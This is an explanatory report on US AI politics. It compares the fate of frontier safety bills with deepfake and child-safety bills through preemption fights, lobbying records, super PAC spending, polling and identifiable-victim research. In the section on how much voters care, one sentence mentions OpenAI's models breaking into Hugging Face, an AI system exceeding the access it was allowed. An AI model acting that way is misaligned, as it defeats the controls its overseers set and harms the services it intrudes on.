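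The SAFE AI Act's timing is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill took effect, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, and models change a great deal in that time. However, a new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the Illinois audit has a similar delay for a similar reason.

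None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The leading House draft in June would have done so, and Senate negotiators still intended to in September. Jacobs describes her proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, the Republican, likes that it leaves room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

Preemption may have held the earlier coalition together. Obernolte led the FRONTIER Act when it limited state laws but is not a sponsor of the version that leaves them in place, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Democrats will control the next Congress and have less need to offer preemption in exchange for votes, but Trump could still veto a bill. Any of the three bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

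### Rivals or allies

On September 16, 2026, while the Senate talks continued, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune and Schumer about frontier risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published the letter (ARI 2026). The signers wanted mandatory government safety standards for advanced AI, independent evaluations of models before companies use them internally or release them, and a federal law that let states pass stricter ones.

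Some signers, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, work mainly on catastrophic risk. Other signers include Common Sense Media, which sponsored California's vetoed chatbot bill; the Tech Oversight Project; the Institute for Family Studies; and Design It For Us, a youth-led group that campaigns for safer social media. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, signed as an individual.

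The child-safety groups signed a letter that put their own cause second. The letter describes advanced AI as posing "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". It mentions child-chatbot rules once, as one of several further measures that "deserve Congress's attention" but are not part of the minimum. Groups that saw frontier safety as competing with their cause would have had little reason to sign. Hawley and Blumenthal also support both causes, sponsoring a frontier bill and the GUARD Act on children's chatbots.

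Signing a letter takes very little effort, though, and legislators have limited time. Stan reports that before the August recess Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In that case child safety did displace the other cause, at least for some weeks. The alliance also did not extend to all the harm-specific causes, since no group that works mainly on intimate-image abuse signed the letter.

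Preemption can unite or divide supporters of child-safety laws and frontier AI laws, depending on how its sponsors write it. The original moratorium threatened both kinds of law, and people concerned about children helped defeat it. The compromise that Blackburn briefly accepted, the December order and the Great American AI Act were all meant to protect child-safety laws but not frontier laws. Blackburn might have stuck with the compromise if its exemption had been firmer. The letter's signers asked Congress to preserve state powers in general, which would rule out a deal that exempts only child-safety laws. But Common Sense Media and the other child-safety groups have not yet had to decide whether to refuse an offer that protects everything they campaigned for.

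## Industry lobbying and campaign spending

If AI bills fail because they would cost companies too much, one would expect companies to fight frontier safety bills harder than deepfake bills. This is hard to check with lobbying records, which rarely show how much a company spent for or against a single bill.

### What lobbying reports leave out

Under a 1995 law, lobbyists in Washington file public reports that name the client, the lobbyists, the subjects they raised and the fee. cainhillier's blog post *Feeling the Elephant* describes one from late 2024, when Microsoft paid a lobbying firm $60,000. The report lists AI along with cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance. An outsider cannot tell from it which subject took up most of the time, whom the lobbyists met or what they asked for.

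State lobbying reports often name the bills a company lobbied on, but usually give only one spending total for all of them. Montana, Colorado, Nebraska, Wisconsin and Idaho also publish which side each lobbyist took, and a pending bill would make New York do the same, according to Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026). For a 2025 Colorado bill on AI and public safety, Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* lists the ACLU as supporting, Comcast as opposing and Amazon as "monitoring", but gives no dollar amounts. Elsewhere, researchers must look for positions in committee documents, such as the California Assembly's analysis of S.B. 53, or in *CHORUS*, an academic dataset that covers 17 state legislatures.

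Some influence does not appear in a company's own lobbying report. Trade associations often lobby in their members' place, as Comstock's *Polls show voters are turning sharply against data centers* found for California's data center bills. Companies also give to charities at a politician's request. Meta made 34 such payments in California in 2025, totaling $1.2 million, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Governor Newsom requested some of them, and his spokesman said the payments do not influence state decisions.

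National lobbying totals are large but too broad to be very useful. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring. But the count includes anyone whose lobbying report mentioned AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles, and the fourth-largest employer of these lobbyists was Intuit, which makes tax software.

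Spending on AI lobbying is also hard to measure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) put fees for AI-related federal lobbying at almost $130 million in 2025, with a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. A later Bloomberg article, reposted by the lobbying firm Mehlman Consulting (2026), gives more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier. That increase implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the reported record, so the two counts probably use different methods.

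### Sums on record for particular bills

The table lists the spending that CalMatters, Lima-Strong and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found in state filings and advertising records. None of the sums covers only one bill.

| Bill | Sums on record | What the sums cover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047 | Google: $10.7 million, July to September 2024. OpenAI: nearly $140,000, all of 2024 | For Google, more than 30 bills; for OpenAI, all its lobbying in California | Vetoed |
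| RAISE Act | American Innovators Network: over $250,000 in lobbying contracts and over $100,000 in online advertisements, 2025 | Other New York bills as well | Signed after a rewrite |
| S.B. 243 and A.B. 1064 (chatbots) | Four industry groups: nearly $500,000. Two advocacy groups: over $95,000. Both for January to June 2025 | Many other technology bills | S.B. 243 signed, A.B. 1064 vetoed |

Of Google's $10.7 million, $9.75 million went to two associations that were running advertisements against bills to make large platforms pay for news. The other $950,000 or so covered everything else, including S.B. 1047. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said of Google's work against it, "It was not a tidal wave of activity", and recalled more of it online than in the Capitol.

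Google's priorities that summer fit the cost explanation. The sponsor of one of the news bills expected it to raise $500 million a year from large platforms, while the cost of S.B. 1047 was much harder to estimate. The governor still vetoed S.B. 1047, so a bill can fail without an enormous lobbying budget against it.

The New York campaign aimed more directly at one bill, the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup funder Y Combinator, spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the bill. These advertisements appeared more than six million times. In advertisements on X, the network warned that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs. The AI Alliance, a separate group of companies and universities, spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements in the last weeks before Governor Hochul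 signed the bill, according to Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. These are small amounts for companies of this size. Alphabet and Meta also focused their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

After failing to stop the RAISE Act in the legislature, the industry groups lobbied the governor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). A coalition of opponents asked for rules on specific misuses of AI instead of the underlying models, in a letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The American Innovators Network argued in its leaflet *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the RAISE Act would do little to protect children or consumers.

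In California, the same network ran advertisements saying A.B. 1064 would "hurt classrooms", while the bill's supporters talked about teenagers who had died. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, later said that social media companies spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) found that claim hard to verify but plausible. Meta spent nearly $5 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025, and Google spent more than $3 million. Both spent much more in the second half of the year than in the first, and both listed A.B. 1064 among the bills they lobbied on.

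The Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act List of Supporting Organizations* includes both TechNet, the trade association that fought A.B. 1064 and the Illinois audit, and Public Citizen, usually a critic of the industry. More than 185 organizations, including technology companies, signed a letter urging the House to pass the Act, according to the committee's *ICYMI*. Because the Act's sponsors faced no organized industry opposition, the side companies took matters more than the amount they spent.

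Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Senate, told Transformer he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies tried to stop his bill on children's online safety two years earlier. That bill, which addressed a present harm to children, became law. If Gounardes is right, companies lobbied just as hard against a costly child-safety bill but had less success.

### The super PACs

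From August 2025 the industry also spent heavily on elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

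A rival network, Public First, started some months later and favors stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

Meta set up its own political committees. In July 2025 it put $20 million into one that would support California candidates who wanted fewer AI regulations. Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to another committee, California Leads. By February 2026, Meta's super PACs were planning to spend $65 million, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026).

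Voters could not always see where the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that The Intercept found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th District. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries.

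Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. The AI money on Bores's side was nearly double the money against him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted stricter rules had at least two candidates to choose from. The loss is therefore weak evidence that sponsoring a frontier safety law cost Bores a seat in Congress.

As of February 2026, most of Leading the Future's advertisements for or against candidates did not mention AI, according to Sludge, which compared this to the cryptocurrency industry's approach in 2024. The group may have doubted that its position on AI was popular, since sponsors usually advertise positions they think are popular. The campaign may still have drawn attention to the subject, and Bores told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

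### The November midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to Stan. In the general election, Leading the Future spent only about $10 million. It put $4.8 million of that into South Carolina's Senate race, where the Republican Darline Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Most of the other races it funded were for safe seats.

Spending in safe seats makes a committee's win rate almost meaningless. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI networks copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

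In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White calculated that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This is weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because most of the spending came from cryptocurrency companies, which spent $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone.

Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Democrats did well regardless of their positions on AI, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. When AI did come up, the issue was mostly data centers. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, though opposing a data center does not imply support for safety frameworks or audits.

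OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

### Costly bills about present harms

Bills on algorithmic discrimination address a harm that is already happening, yet they have fared worse than frontier safety bills. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of a bill's cost from the effect of how far off the harm is.

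Pluribus News reported that Governor Jared Polis reluctantly signed Colorado's 2024 AI law, the first of its kind. He soon agreed with its author, Senator Robert Rodriguez, to revise it with the technology industry before it took effect. In August 2025, legislators considered four competing bills on the subject in a six-day special session. More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill in the 100-member legislature, according to an Axios Denver count cited in Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*.

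The lobbyists had different goals. Amazon and large health care companies each hired several, and businesses that use AI have different interests from those that build it. One committee version of Rodriguez's bill would have shifted more of the burden to developers, according to LexisNexis' *Possible Changes Coming to CO AI Law & More* (2025). Another bill would have limited the law to employment and public safety and exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees. A House committee rejected it 8 to 4, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *HB25B-1009* (2025). Consumer and labor groups complained that technology and venture capital groups kept changing their demands, according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. Legislators delayed the law in 2025 and scaled it back in 2026.

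Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, vetoed a similar bill in 2025, arguing that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and that the bill would burden small firms and startups most. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, had stopped a bill like Colorado's in 2024 by threatening to veto it.

California's legislature considered its own discrimination bill in 2024, alongside S.B. 1047. Nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed it, including Pfizer, the health insurer Blue Shield of California and the dating app Bumble, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. The discrimination bill never reached the governor, while S.B. 1047, which drew a narrower range of opponents, did.

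Discrimination bills, which address a present harm, met at least as much resistance as frontier safety bills, so the distance of the harm does not look like the main obstacle. The number of businesses that would have to comply seems to matter more. This is slightly at odds with Wilson's scheme, which predicts the hardest fight when costs fall on a few companies. A discrimination law affects thousands of businesses, but many are large enough to hire their own lobbyists. Frontier laws affect only a few developers, some of which supported them by 2026.

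Discrimination bills are still consistent with the identifiable-victim explanation, however. People rejected for a job by an algorithm may never find out why, so sponsors have few victims to bring to a hearing. Maryland may provide a test of the explanation. State Senator Katie Fry Hester's bills on high-risk AI and on companion chatbots both stalled amid industry opposition, but she expects a bill on children's chatbots to do better next year, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*.

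### Did the money change the outcome?

Heavy lobbying and failure could go together even if lobbying achieved nothing, because companies spend the most against bills that threaten them, and those bills might fail for other reasons. Legislators passed all four bills for which lobbying figures are available. Governors then vetoed bills or had them rewritten, perhaps because one governor is easier to persuade than a whole legislature.

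But governors also have their own reasons to veto bills. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress correctly predicted that Newsom would veto S.B. 1047, reasoning that the governor saw technology as the "crown jewel of California's economy". A governor who believes that might veto a bill even without being lobbied.

Companies that supported safety bills also spent money on lobbying. Anthropic, which backed S.B. 53 and the Illinois law, spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Both companies have many other interests in Washington, so these figures don't measure their spending on safety bills.

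A political committee could also influence legislators by frightening them, without spending its money. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a group that supports AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators "see that war chest" and worry about their own next election. Strong fear would probably have reduced the number of frontier safety bills after Leading the Future appeared in August 2025, but the number seems to have risen slightly in 2026. Legislators may still have introduced weaker bills than they would have otherwise, which a count of bills would not show.

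## What opinion polls show

In polls, large majorities of Americans favor both AI laws on deepfakes and child safety and bills on catastrophic AI risk. The polls therefore do not support the explanation that the catastrophic-risk bills stalled because voters did not want them.

### Asking the same people about both

Most polls cover only one kind of measure. The best comparison is in *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of 3,610 registered voters by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation in February 2024. Respondents first read a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal. Experts on both sides had reviewed this material. The program put some of the same proposals to 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 for *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial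 Intelligence* (2025).

| Proposal | Support, 2024 | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Support, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban sharing sexual deepfakes without consent | 86% | 85% | 87% | Not reported |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 83% | 86% | 80% |
| Test decision-making AI before use | 81% | 76% | 88% | 79% |
| Let the government audit decision-making AI | 77% | 74% | 82% | 78% |
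| Create an international agency to inspect large-scale AI | 77% | 71% | 84% | Not reported |
| Create a federal AI agency | 74% | 68% | 81% | Not reported |
| Make companies disclose how decision-making AI was trained | 72% | 67% | 81% | 74% |

The deepfake bans are the most popular, but only 14 points separate the table's top and bottom rows. Of these proposals, the international agency is the closest to frontier safety. The tests, audits and disclosure rules would apply to AI that makes decisions about matters such as hiring, lending and health care, so they resemble the bills on algorithmic discrimination. Legislators have largely given up on those bills, even though 81% of voters favored testing. The proposal on sexual deepfakes came partly from the DEFIANCE Act.

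In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of 1,690 adults wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on the most powerful AI systems, and 89% wanted independent review before deployment. Eighty percent would let the federal government block the release of a risky system. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) found similar support, 84%, for protecting people's voices and likenesses from deepfakes.

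But many of Verasight's respondents probably had no firm view. The published answers on disclosure add up to 100% with no undecided group. When Verasight let people say they were unsure who should have the final say in safety disputes, 35% did. Of the rest, about three times as many chose the government as chose the companies.

### Three ways to describe S.B. 1047

In 2024, Californians seemed to support or oppose S.B. 1047 depending on who polled them. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% in favor in July. The institute campaigns for policies against catastrophic AI risk and uses polls to press lawmakers to adopt them.

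In August, the polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online and found that only 28% supported the bill (Rosenblatt, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024). The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, identified this as a Chamber of Commerce poll.

The AI Policy Institute then wrote a question with Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, who is skeptical of regulating AI. They put it to 1,018 likely voters on September 13 and 14, and the institute published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

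| | AI Policy Institute, July | Rosenblatt, August | AI Policy Institute with Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the bill | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a developer did not take precautions | A new agency to decide how AI models can be developed, and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups | Safety protocols, audits, certification, a new state board and civil actions by the attorney general |
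| Case for it | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Same as July |
| Case against it | It would hit small and open-source developers hardest | Companies, investment and jobs would leave California | It could concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

Bold Decision did not mention safety in its question, and in the previous question it had told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The new agency had some basis in early versions of the bill, but few small startups could have afforded to train a model expensive enough for the bill to cover. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist told The American Prospect it was surprising that only 46% of respondents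 opposed the bill after such a slanted question.

Polls from the bill's supporters also varied. The AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* reported 65% support in early August, and a later poll by the same group found 70%. In September, Economic Security California Action, which backed the bill, released a national YouGov survey of 1,136 voters that found about 80% support.

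The September poll with Ball is the most trustworthy of these because people who disagreed about the bill agreed on the question. Answers to its follow-up questions suggest some of the support was weak. When the pollsters asked respondents which side's arguments they agreed with, supporters led by 54% to 28%. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, the lead shrank to 48% to 33%. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks later, he was probably going against a majority of voters, though their views weren't settled.

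Wording also affected answers about who should regulate AI. Bold Decision's respondents preferred the federal government to the states by 51% to 25%. In the September poll, which raised the possibility that Congress would do nothing, 47% wanted California to take the lead and 34% wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

### Opinion by late 2026

Americans have become more worried about AI since 2021. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In June 2026, 52% of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of almost six to one. The ratio was about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021.

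Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be badly biased. The Program for Public Consultation used online samples that were not random, so its exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The small gap in support between its deepfake and testing proposals is probably more reliable, since the same people answered both questions.

An AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

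In the same month, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. But the question asked only about what AI "could potentially" do, so someone who thinks the danger is remote could still be somewhat concerned. The 38% is a safer measure of serious worry.

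The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Frontier safety bills also aim to stop people from using AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure, so this finding is not an argument against them.

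### Where the parties differ

In 2024, Republican and Democratic voters supported the two deepfake bans at nearly the same rate, with a gap of only two or three points. The gap was 8 to 14 points on the Maryland survey's proposals that did not concern deepfakes. It was 15 points on S.B. 1047, which 68% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans favored in the September poll.

The Maryland researchers found no such gap in 2025, when 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported testing decision-making AI before use. They had switched from surveying registered voters to surveying all adults, which makes the change hard to interpret.

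Other surveys suggest that by 2026 Democrats were much more concerned about AI than Republicans. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

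Liberals have only recently become more worried than conservatives about AI causing human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while it went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

This may help explain why only Democratic-led states have frontier safety laws while both parties pass deepfake laws. But most Republican voters want more AI regulation, and AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties give high priority to human control of AI. They differ more on how to regulate it. About 6 in 10 Democrats told Fox News (2026) that the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone.

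### How much voters care

Voters can support a bill without voting against politicians who block it. AI regulation has had little salience, pollsters' term for how much an issue affects people's votes. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged in 2024 that AI was less salient than other issues because its effects had so far been moderate.

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list (*Most Important Problem*, 2026). The category for advances in computers and technology drew 1% or less each month from April to September 2026. Some people worried about AI may have answered "jobs" instead, which Gallup would presumably count elsewhere. Still, the category's share did not rise even after Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

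Issues other than AI dominated the midterms. The economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026).

Data centers were the main exception. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error.

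Some of the opposition to data centers may reflect a wish for AI rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 57% of respondents would ban a local data center if the alternative to a ban included no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if it included mandatory safeguards. The institute favors such safeguards, so this result supports its own position.

Surveys provide less evidence about which dangers people would name for themselves. Annenberg asked people what impact they expected AI to have over ten years on a list of areas it might affect, which did not include catastrophes. People were most negative about privacy (69% expected harm), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver whose first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but one interview is weak evidence of national opinion.

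The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing how much voters care about different AI issues. In May 2026, the group commissioned polls of 866 likely voters in Jay Obernolte's California district and 637 in Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district. It was campaigning at the time against the two representatives' bill to limit state AI laws.

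| Response | Obernolte's district | Trahan's district |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose weakening catastrophic-risk laws | 56% | 63% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who would weaken them | 43% | 58% |
| Oppose weakening chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who would weaken them | 53% | 66% |

In Obernolte's district, nearly equal shares of voters opposed weakening chatbot laws and catastrophic-risk laws, but the share who said the issue mattered to their choice of candidate was 10 points higher for chatbots. In Trahan's Massachusetts district, both shares were 8 points higher for chatbots. The polls are only modest evidence that voters care more about protecting children from chatbots than about preventing catastrophes, because people tend to overstate how much a single issue will change their vote and Massachusetts does not appear to have a companion-chatbot law to weaken.

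Common Sense Media, another campaign group, reports in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025. When told in the question that blocking state laws could roll back protections for children, 70% opposed doing so.

### What popularity can explain

Popularity alone cannot explain why the two kinds of bill fared differently. Deepfake bans are somewhat more popular than S.B. 1047 was, but they have more support than they need to pass, and the DEFIANCE Act and the federal election bills stalled anyway. Salience may partly explain why child-safety bills passed. It explains less about deepfake laws, since hardly anyone names deepfakes as the country's most important problem either.

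Low salience helps explain how officials could block popular bills of both kinds. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a better job on AI, and those who chose a party split almost evenly. A governor who vetoes a frontier safety bill, or a House leader who never schedules a vote on deepfakes, can therefore expect to lose few voters over it. Lobbyists, donors and the official's own judgment can then have more influence on the decision.

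## Experiments on identified victims and on prevention

In a 1968 essay on the value of saving lives, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined that strangers would mail money to a six-year-old girl who needed an expensive operation to live until Christmas. But hardly anyone would give money on hearing that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would get slightly worse and a few more patients would die. Schelling distinguished an individual life, like the girl's, from the statistical lives of the patients, whom nobody can name in advance.

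A chatbot bill named after a dead teenager resembles the appeal for the girl in Schelling's example, while a frontier safety bill resembles the sales tax. But psychologists have mostly tested his idea by asking people for small donations, and the results may not apply to support for a tax or a law.

### The donation experiments

A named victim usually comes with a face, an age and a story, so people may be responding to those details rather than to the fact that the victim is a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed these details in a laboratory game at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student received $10 in tokens, and half then lost the money by drawing a card. Students who kept their money could share it with one who had lost it, whom they knew only by a number. Some drew that number before deciding how much to give, and others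 drew it just afterward.

The results cover 76 students. Those who already had a number gave $3.42 on average, and those who did not gave $2.12. About the same share of each group gave nothing, so the difference came from how much the others gave.

The second experiment used a real charity. The researchers paid 234 people around Pittsburgh $5 each to fill out an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for money to build a house for a poor family. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen one of them or that it was about to. Neither version revealed which family would get the house. People gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if it had not.

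When the researchers showed the two letters to 42 other students, both groups reported similar sympathy. The researchers therefore found no evidence that stronger sympathy for the chosen family explains the result.

Small and Loewenstein also list four possible causes of the effect, drawn from earlier research. Identified victims are more vivid, their harm is certain, and it has already happened, so someone can be blamed for it. They also make up the whole group at risk, since saving one trapped child saves everyone in that well. A frontier safety bill lacks the first three advantages. The earlier research best supported the fourth, which could help or hurt the case for a bill depending on the share of people at risk. The death tolls that count as a catastrophe in state bills are a tiny fraction of the population, but human extinction would kill everyone. If people responded mainly to proportion,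 warnings of extinction ought to be very effective.

The best-known experiments are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers again paid people $5 for a survey and then asked them to donate, this time to Save the Children. One letter had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger. The other gave statistics about millions of hungry people in several African countries. The researchers also varied how much people thought about the choice.

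| Experiment | People | Condition | Average gift, Rokia | Average gift, statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 121 | No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| First | 121 | Short lesson on the identifiable victim effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Third | 159 | Letters shown separately | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Fourth | 165 | After questions about feelings | $2.34 | About $1.50 |
| Fourth | 165 | After arithmetic problems | $1.19 | About $1.50 |

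The second experiment, with 99 people, tested whether the wording of the lesson had biased the first experiment's results, and found no sign that it had. In the third, another group saw Rokia's picture together with the statistics and gave $1.43 on average, much less than people who saw only her picture.

Thinking harder reduced gifts to Rokia without increasing gifts to anyone else. This is a problem for the theory that victims' stories get laws passed. Legislators usually hear a parent's testimony alongside a staff analysis full of numbers and objections, which is closer to the condition in which Rokia lost her advantage. But a legislator choosing which of several hundred bills to read may decide quickly and by feel.

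### How large the effect is

Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis combined 41 estimates from earlier studies of how identifying a victim affects helping. The average correlation was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the margin of error only just excluded zero.

A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ. Gifts in the first Rokia experiment had a standard deviation of about $2, so an average effect would be about 20 cents out of $5. The actual gap among participants who weren't given the lesson was $1.66.

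The effect was clearest for a single identified victim, with a correlation of 0.10. For identified groups, it was slightly negative and not distinguishable from zero. Lee and Feeley also found the effect more reliable when the victim was a child, was poor, appeared in a photograph or bore little responsibility for their situation, and when people gave real money. Only the difference between one victim and a group was statistically significant, so the other findings are tentative. The victims in these studies were poor, sick or injured, and no category covered people abused by someone else, as in a sexual deepfake.

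Later work gives more reason to doubt the effect. Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same studies with a method that accounts for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and estimated the correlation at 0.002, which is effectively zero. They also repeated parts of the Rokia research, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that attempt as failed. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving, and at most 0.3% after allowing for the margin of error.

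Maier and colleagues asked about hypothetical donations, whereas Rokia's donors gave cash, which might explain some of the difference. It can't explain a second failed replication, because both the original study and the repeat used hypothetical money. In 2005, Kogut and Ritov asked 120 people how much they would give to sick children, and they offered the most to a single identified child. When other researchers repeated the study with 1,835 Americans, neither identifying the children nor reducing their number from eight to one made a difference.

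Some of the confusion is over what counts as the identifiable victim effect. Deborah Small said on the podcast Social Science Bites that some tests compare one victim with many, while others compare a picture with statistics. The first comparison has somewhat better support. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims attracted less help. Overall, the evidence suggests that a photograph of one needy child may raise donations a little, and that just naming a victim probably does not.

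### Stories and names in legislatures

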